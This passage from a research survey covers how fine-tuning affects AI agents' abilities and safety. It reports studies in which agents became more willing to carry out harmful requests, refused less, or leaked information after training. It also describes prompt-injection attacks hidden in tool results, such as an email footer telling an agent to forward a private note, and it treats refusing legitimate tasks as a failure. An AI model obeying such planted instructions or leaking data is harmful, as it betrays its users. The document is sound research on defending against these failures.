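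Fine-tuning can also weaken instruction following. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on specialised data, not agent trajectories, lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. On maths problems with extra requirements, such as answering only in lowercase, the strict instruction-following score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. After one version of Qwen3-8B was trained to answer nutrition questions, the share of non-food questions it recognised as such fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. An airline agent trained only on refunds might similarly treat a question about lost baggage as a refund request.

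### Fewer refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on ordinary coding tasks and then gave them harmful ones:

| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
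| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

After training, an agent may complete more harmful tasks because it fails less often at what it attempts, not because it is more willing to do harm. In Hahm and colleagues' web-browsing test, training on ordinary web tasks raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B completed from 14% to 57%, but it also raised the share the model refused from 3% to 13%. Llama did become less cautious, with its refusals falling from 32% to 8%. Either way, the trained agent does more damage when someone misuses it.

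Removing bad actions from the training data may not be enough to prevent harmful behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes SFT on synthetic tool-use runs that included adversarial behaviour. In a scenario that tempted the agent to leak information, Llama 3.3 70B leaked it 4.6% of the time before training and about 24% after. Training on a filtered version of the data led to about the same rate as training on the unfiltered version. The effect was narrow, since blackmail stayed below 3% and tests for scheming found none.

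### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to mix general examples into the training data. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, generated such examples for developers who don't have the model's original training data. They report that the mixture preserved general abilities while improving performance on the specialised task. *OffSeeker* (2026) added a small share of other tasks to a research agent's search trajectories so that the agent would keep skills such as running code. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding chat and instruction-following examples for the same reason. RL may also do less damage than SFT, as four studies cited in *TMS* (2026) found.

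A penalty for moving away from the original model worked poorly for Li and colleagues. With Qwen3.5-4B, it roughly halved the drift but didn't protect the other abilities. They conclude that such a penalty doesn't prevent the losses, though with Qwen3-4B-Thinking it recovered 35 of the 54 lost tool-calling tasks. It also erased that model's gain in software repair.

Li and colleagues' own method varies how strongly the model imitates each turn. They show the original model the agent's next action as a hint and measure how much more likely the text of that turn becomes. The strength of imitation is

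α = (total rise in probability with the hint) / (total room for a rise)

Suppose a turn has a single token, and the model gives it a 40% chance without the hint and 70% with it. The rise is 30 points out of a possible 60, so α is 0.5. Training then aims halfway between the model's original prediction and full imitation. If the hint barely raises the chance, the text probably reflects the teacher's style, and the model mostly keeps its old behaviour.

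This turn-weighted SFT kept most of the gains with few losses elsewhere. The evidence is weaker that weighting individual turns matters. When Li and colleagues used the average strength, 0.35, for every turn, Qwen3.5-4B solved fewer repair tasks (50 instead of 59) but more programming problems (72 instead of 61). It averaged 61.0% over the four tests, compared with 62.1% for the weighted version.

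Added text can also repair some of what training breaks. Hahm and colleagues searched for a sentence to place at the start of the agent's reply that would make it refuse harmful tasks and still do ordinary ones. Starting every reply with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web requests, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The automatically chosen sentences raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only about 2 points. Position also mattered, as Llama refused 79.4% of harmful web requests with a sentence at the start of its reply, but only 14.3% with one optimised for the end of the user's message.

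### Can training make an agent safer than prompting?

Training can improve safety when the examples are about safety. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) introduces FATE, a method that trains an agent on corrected versions of its own failures. The agent attempts a task, a program identifies what went wrong, and the same model proposes eight repairs. The program tests the repairs and discards any in which the agent follows an attacker or stays safe only by refusing a legitimate task. The model then learns from the best remaining repairs, first with SFT and then with RL.

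FATE was compared with prompting methods and external filters on Qwen3-8B, with results averaged over three seeds. The attacks hide instructions in tool results, such as an email footer telling the agent to forward a private note.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
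| ReAct prompting | 73.6% | 18.4% | 65.6% | 76.8% |
| Reflexion (prompting with lessons from past failures) | 67.4% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 78.1% |
| Filter on the available tools | 55.2% | 31.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Detector for hidden instructions | 60.4% | 34.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 83.6% |

FATE had the best score in every column, and it refused fewer ordinary requests than the untrained model did. These results depended on the choice of training examples. Training directly on the failed runs made the agent slightly worse than no training, with 83.4% of attacks succeeding.

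FATE cut successful attacks by 33.5% compared with the undefended model, but by about one point compared with the tool filter. The paper's abstract presents the 33.5% as a comparison with strong baselines, which overstates FATE's advantage over other defences. More than half of the attacks still succeeded, so an airline couldn't rely on this training alone.

The comparison also doesn't show that training beats a good safety prompt, because ReAct and Reflexion are general methods, not safety prompts. Yin and colleagues could have given a prompt optimiser such as GEPA the same failures and feedback. Reflexion, which comes closest to that, cut harmful compliance from 71.9% to 28.1% without changing the weights.

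### Optimising a prompt within limits

Prompt optimisation can handle requirements beyond average success as well. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, searched for system prompts for τ²-bench that would complete as many tasks as possible while staying within limits on three costs: transfers to a human, extra tool calls and the length of the prompt. CAPO scores each prompt as

score = success − Σ λᵢ × (costᵢ − limitᵢ)

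where λᵢ is the weight on cost i. After each round, λᵢ rises if the best prompt exceeds the limit and falls if it has room to spare. If the airline's agent transfers too many customers, for example, the next rewrites concentrate on transfers. The version of GEPA in the comparison also saw every cost, but gave each a fixed weight.

| Domain and model | Starting prompt | GEPA | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
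| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40.0% | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% |

CAPO met every limit in all six settings. The starting prompt and GEPA each did so only for the airline with GPT-5-mini. Some of the failures were narrow, such as GEPA's retail prompt for GPT-5-mini, which missed the limit on tool calls by 1.6 points. For the airline with GPT-5.1, Dong and colleagues' best acceptable prompt scored 10 points lower than the starting prompt, although they write that it never did worse. That difference is two tasks, because the airline test has only 20, while the others have 40.

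Another experiment compared prompting with training on the same model. One approach used RL to train a separate Qwen3-8B to rewrite the prompt and left the agent's weights unchanged. The other trained the agent itself with RL. With a Qwen3-8B agent, the rewritten prompts met all the limits in all three domains, while the trained agent met them in one. With Qwen3-32B, both approaches met the limits in all three domains, but the prompted agent completed more tasks. Under the stricter of two penalty settings, the trained Qwen3-32B met every airline limit but completed no airline tasks.

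The prompt search adjusted its penalties as it ran, while the agent's training kept them fixed. Training the agent with adjustable penalties would have been a fairer test and might have avoided that last result.

CAPO's prompts held up fairly well when the tasks changed. A prompt found by searching on some clusters of airline tasks still met all the limits on different clusters, with a modest drop in success. The search was more sensitive to errors in measuring the costs. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to those measurements, the airline and telecom prompts broke at least one limit.

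The limits apply to averages, so an agent can keep its transfers low overall and still transfer the same customer every time. Dong and colleagues warn that an optimised prompt doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions. For the airline, that would mean changing the cancellation tool so that it blocks the cancellation of an uninsured economy booking, whatever the model outputs.
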